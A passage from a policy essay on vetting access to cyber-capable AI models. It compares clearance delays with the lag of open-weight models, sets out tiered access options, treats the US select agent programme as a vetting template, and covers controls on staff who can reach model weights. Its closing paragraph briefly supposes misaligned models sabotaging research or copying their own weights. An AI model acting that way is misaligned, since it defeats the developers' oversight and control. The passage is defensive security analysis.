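Finally, a tester can develop an exploit against a copy of the software on her own computer without needing permission from any target's owner, then use it elsewhere or sell it. Williams sold exploits rather than attacks on particular systems, so a check on targets would not have stopped him.

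Even so, the check would replace a user's word with evidence from somebody else, and it need not burden most defenders. Someone studying malware or reading the logs of an attack on her own company does not have to connect to anybody else's machine. A company with a bug bounty could publish one signed scope for all participants.

### What a delay buys

A company that denies access to someone who would misuse its model may only delay them, because they can wait for a comparable open-weight model, which anyone can download. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated in July 2026 that leading open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks.

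The range comes from two kinds of test. On short tasks that each test a particular skill, GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well as Opus 4.6 from February. In simulated attacks on whole networks, it performed about as well as Opus 4.5 from the previous November. AISI considers the second comparison weaker evidence because it used fewer tests.

Open-weight models were also cheaper. An attempt at a simulated network attack cost about $85 with either Opus model and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, so someone who waits for an open-weight model to misuse does not pay more.

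Let *L* be the lag between a hosted model and a comparable open-weight one, and *D* the time a defender waits for approval after the hosted model's release. Her head start over someone who has to wait for the open-weight model is then:

*H* = *L* − *D*

The table combines Anthropic's targets with the clearance times reported earlier. It assumes the defender applies on the day of release, and uses 120 days for four months and 210 days for seven.

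| Check | Wait | Head start with a 4-month lag | Head start with a 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Defense Access (target) | 2 days | 118 days | 208 days |
| Anthropic's Red Team Access (target) | 14 days | 106 days | 196 days |
| Top Secret clearance, all agencies, fastest 90% | 148 days | None, 28 days late | 62 days |
| Secret clearance, contractors | 197 days | None, 77 days late | 13 days |
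| Top Secret clearance, contractors | 243 days | None, 123 days late | None, 33 days late |

A contractor who had to wait for a Top Secret clearance would get access to the hosted model after everyone else could download a comparable one. Anthropic's checks delay defenders much less, although its Red Team reviews have been taking longer than two weeks.

The comparison makes clearances look somewhat worse than they are, because a person can get one before a model comes out and use it for later models too. A slow check can therefore suit a permanent team that expects to need strong models for years, but not a company that has just discovered an intruder and needs a model immediately.

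A head start also helps only if defenders fix the flaws they find. Suppose an approved researcher reports a flaw 30 days after a model's release, the software's maker takes 60 days to fix it, and a hospital takes another 45 to install the update. The hospital is protected from that flaw on day 135, which is in time if the head start lasts seven months but two weeks late if it lasts four.

The lag for the strongest models may be longer, because AISI's estimate does not predict how soon open-weight models will match Mythos Preview. A later British and American evaluation found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive cyber tasks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Refusing a misuser access to the best hosted model might therefore delay them by more than seven months. But Kimi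 K3's safeguards did not block exploit development, so once a model like it matches the hosted one, vetting people for the hosted model will mostly inconvenience defenders.

### Promote, manage or deny access

If the value of a restriction depends on what else an attacker can use, developers should not treat every model alike. Under the strategy of differential access, they would shape who gets advanced cyber capabilities so that defenders gain more than attackers. The strategy has three options, which can overlap.

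| Option | Suitable capabilities | Who gets access | Similar current practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote Access | Lower risk, or already matched by open-weight models | Anyone, with extra help for important defenders | Help with secure code review in general models |
| Manage Access | Medium risk | Vetted users, in tiers | Defense Access, Daybreak Blue |
| Deny by Default | Highest risk, such as giving a small gang the hacking power of a state | A few selected defenders | Project Glasswing at its launch |

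A developer first rates the model's cyber skill from 0 (none) to 6 (equal to a well-resourced state's). Restrictions should match the model's highest score in any area, so a model that scores 2 at one kind of task and 5 at another should be restricted as a 5. The developer then considers how securely each defender could use the model and how much other people depend on that defender.

These two criteria can conflict. A maker of operating systems probably does well on both, but a small water company that matters a great deal to its customers may have nobody who can supervise an agent or protect its login. Refusing the company any help would leave it exposed, so the AI developer could run the model itself and share only the results, as Anthropic does with Claude Security.

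Even under Deny by Default, a developer or government could offer a service that imitates an attack by a foreign state and reports the results to the defender. No one would have to trust the defender with the model, but the defender would have to let the service into its systems, and a bank might reasonably refuse.

Another advantage of differential access over a fixed rule is that developers can relax the restrictions on each model as open-weight models catch up. A model might start under Deny by Default, move to Manage Access once the most important defenders have repaired their systems, and later need no special restrictions.

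The main weakness of the criteria is that they assess organisations rather than the individuals in them. Trenchant would probably have scored well on security even while its general manager was selling its exploits. Large organisations also tend to score better than independent researchers, who may find just as many flaws.

### How the United States approves people to handle pathogens

A developer who wants to vet individuals could borrow from the system used for American biology laboratories. The US government keeps a list of select agents and toxins, including ricin and the pathogens that cause anthrax and smallpox, and nobody may handle them without approval. The health and agriculture departments run the programme, and the FBI checks the people seeking approval.

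The Federal Select Agent Program's *Security Risk Assessments* explains that a microbiologist cannot apply on her own for access to select agents. An official at her laboratory first names her in an application, and the programme issues her a unique number. She fills in an FBI form, the official signs it, and the laboratory sends it to the FBI with her fingerprints. FBI analysts search criminal, immigration, national security and other databases, according to the FBI's *BRAG SRA Overview*. The programme uses the result to decide whether to grant her access.

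The analysts look for specific legal bars, including a conviction for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison, unlawful drug use, and citizenship of a country that the United States lists as a sponsor of terrorism (unless the applicant is an American permanent resident). They don't have to weigh facts against each other, as Linh's adjudicator did with an uncle in Hanoi and a good repayment record.

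This makes the check faster and more predictable than a clearance. The FBI had a backlog of 3,855 applications in November 2003, soon after the programme began, but by the end of 2004 it was routinely finishing them within 45 days. It also set up an appeals process for people it found to be barred.

The Federal Select Agent Program reported that 8,902 people had approval at the end of 2024. It granted 4,210 approvals that year, including renewals, and barred 18 people, seven of them because they were in the country unlawfully. That is one refusal for about every 234 approvals. These figures don't show whether few unsuitable people apply, since laboratories choose whom to put forward, or whether the check misses most of them.

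A records check would miss a scientist with no criminal record who decided to steal a sample. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an Army scientist who worked with anthrax, sent the letters that killed five people in 2001, though he died before trial. Laboratories that handle the most dangerous biological agents must now keep assessing whether staff are suitable, and must immediately remove a person's access if one of the legal bars applies to them, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Suitability Assessment Program Guidance*.

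The Federal Select Agent Program also controls laboratories and the agents they hold. Inspectors made 196 visits in 2024, when 230 institutions were registered. A laboratory needs permission before it transfers an agent. According to the programme's *FAQ*, a visitor who has no way to get hold of an agent does not need a check but should have an approved escort.

An AI version of the vetting scheme for laboratory workers would suit a testing firm's red team fairly well. The firm would register and accept inspections, and the government would check each tester against a short list of disqualifying criteria. The scale looks manageable, since the number of approved laboratory workers is similar to the "thousands" of professionals in OpenAI's programme.

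It would suit independent researchers much less well, because they have no laboratory that could nominate them or be inspected. Users can also send requests to a model from anywhere with an internet connection, so inspectors would learn less than they do from a building where materials are kept in a locked freezer.

### Who should decide

In most cases, AI companies currently decide who gets access to advanced AI. Reddie argues that responsibility has moved from governments to firms, which have become "de facto gatekeepers for strategically important technologies" but have commercial incentives that may conflict with the public interest. A company might approve a large customer too easily, or refuse a small security firm that competes with one of its partners.

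Companies have important advantages. They understand their own models, can see how members use them, can make vetting decisions in days and can close an account within minutes. But neither Anthropic nor OpenAI offers an independent appeal, and neither can search intelligence files.

When each company vets applicants separately, misusers also get several chances. Suppose three companies each reject 80% of the misusers who apply and 5% of the honest applicants. If their mistakes were independent, a misuser who applied to all three would have a 49% chance of being accepted by at least one (1 − 0.8<sup>3</sup>), while all three would reject only one honest applicant in 8,000. But the companies rely on similar evidence, so their mistakes probably overlap. That would make the misuser's chance of acceptance lower than 49% and the honest applicant's chance of being rejected by all three higher than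 1 in 8,000.

A government could run a single check for all companies. It already holds the relevant records, and clearance holders and select agent applicants can challenge its decisions. But government checks can become slow, as security clearances have, and officials can quickly impose a crude rule based on nationality, as they did in the June 2026 export order. The select agent rules use nationality much more narrowly, but they still exclude some people for their nationality rather than for anything they have done.

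Foreign users have a further reason to object to an American government check. A security team in Tokyo would have to send personal details to Washington to protect Japanese systems. Allied governments could instead check their own residents and tell the AI company only whether each person had passed. The governments would have to agree on a common standard, and the company would have to trust them even though their own agencies might want the same tools.

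Anthropic has raised the idea of an independent body. Such a body could set the criteria and hear appeals without selling the model or answering to a minister. CREST's member firms elected its executive, which made its handling of the exam leak harder to trust. A body for AI access would therefore need more than independence from AI companies. Its funding should not depend on approving applicants, and its appeal panels should not include members from competing firms.

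Dividing the work among institutions would probably be better than giving it all to one. The independent body could publish the criteria and decide appeals, governments could report whether they found a legal reason to deny access, and companies could monitor use and suspend access in an emergency. The independent body should decide appeals within days, because a defender who wins six months later has lost most of her head start over attackers.

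This arrangement could also admit people without an employer. A researcher might qualify with a record of reporting security flaws and references from the system owners who fixed them. Explaining her work to a reviewer would also give her a better chance than an automated check that rejects her without saying why.

The strongest objection to a shared system is that its mistakes would be more serious. If the vetting body wrongly refused an applicant, that person could lose access to every participating company's model. Its register would also attract foreign intelligence services. The body could reduce this risk by storing only the result of each check and deleting passport copies and interview notes, but it would still need a list of approved people.

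### Staff who can reach the weights

All of these proposals concern users, who receive a model's answers. Some employees of an AI company can access the model's weights, and an employee who copied them could give a foreign government the whole model.

The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), from the non-profit SL5 Task Force, would therefore require much stricter vetting of these employees than either company applies to customers. Its measures are designed for top-priority operations by the most capable states, with an assumed attack equivalent to 1,000 people working for years with up to $1 billion. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft, but that does not mean either company has adopted it.

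The draft would place every job at an AI laboratory in one of five sensitivity levels, from ordinary corporate work to custody of the weights. All staff would complete a "Private SF-86", modelled on the questionnaire that Linh filled in for her clearance. At the two highest levels, the laboratory would also interview employees and their referees. It would screen everyone again at regular intervals, from every 18 months at the lowest level to every 13 months at the highest.

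The obligations also increase with access. Employees at the third level and above would have to report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. Those at the fourth would also have to report their travel, and those at the fifth would accept restrictions on what they do after they leave. These last restrictions resemble the ones Congress imposed on former intelligence staff after Project Raven, but would be set by contract rather than by law.

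Thiergart and colleagues supplement vetting with controls under which a thief like Williams would need an accomplice. Two people would have to approve critical operations on protected models. At least two authorised people would have to be present in the most secure areas, and even staff at the fourth level would need an escort there.

The machines that hold the weights would also have a physical limit on how fast data can leave. If a model's weights fill two terabytes and the connection carries one megabit a second, copying them all would take about 185 days of uninterrupted transfer, which gives the laboratory time to notice. The limit would work even if the thief had passed every vetting interview, but it would also make training one model across several sites harder.

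Private vetting is inherently limited. A laboratory can ask an employee about her foreign contacts, but it cannot check her answer against intelligence files, and a foreign intelligence service would prepare its recruit for the interview. Laboratories may therefore need classified contracts, an arrangement to share information with the government, or new legal powers.

American security clearances are generally open only to citizens, and AI laboratories employ many foreign researchers. If laboratories had to get clearances for everyone with access to model weights, they could lose some of the people who know how to secure the weights. A private vetting scheme could include those researchers, but it would have less evidence about them than a government would.

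The draft also leaves to later versions any measures specific to insider threats from misaligned models, which it recognises might sabotage research or copy their own weights. A laboratory can limit what such a model can access and require people to approve its actions, but it cannot vet the model through background checks or interviews with referees.
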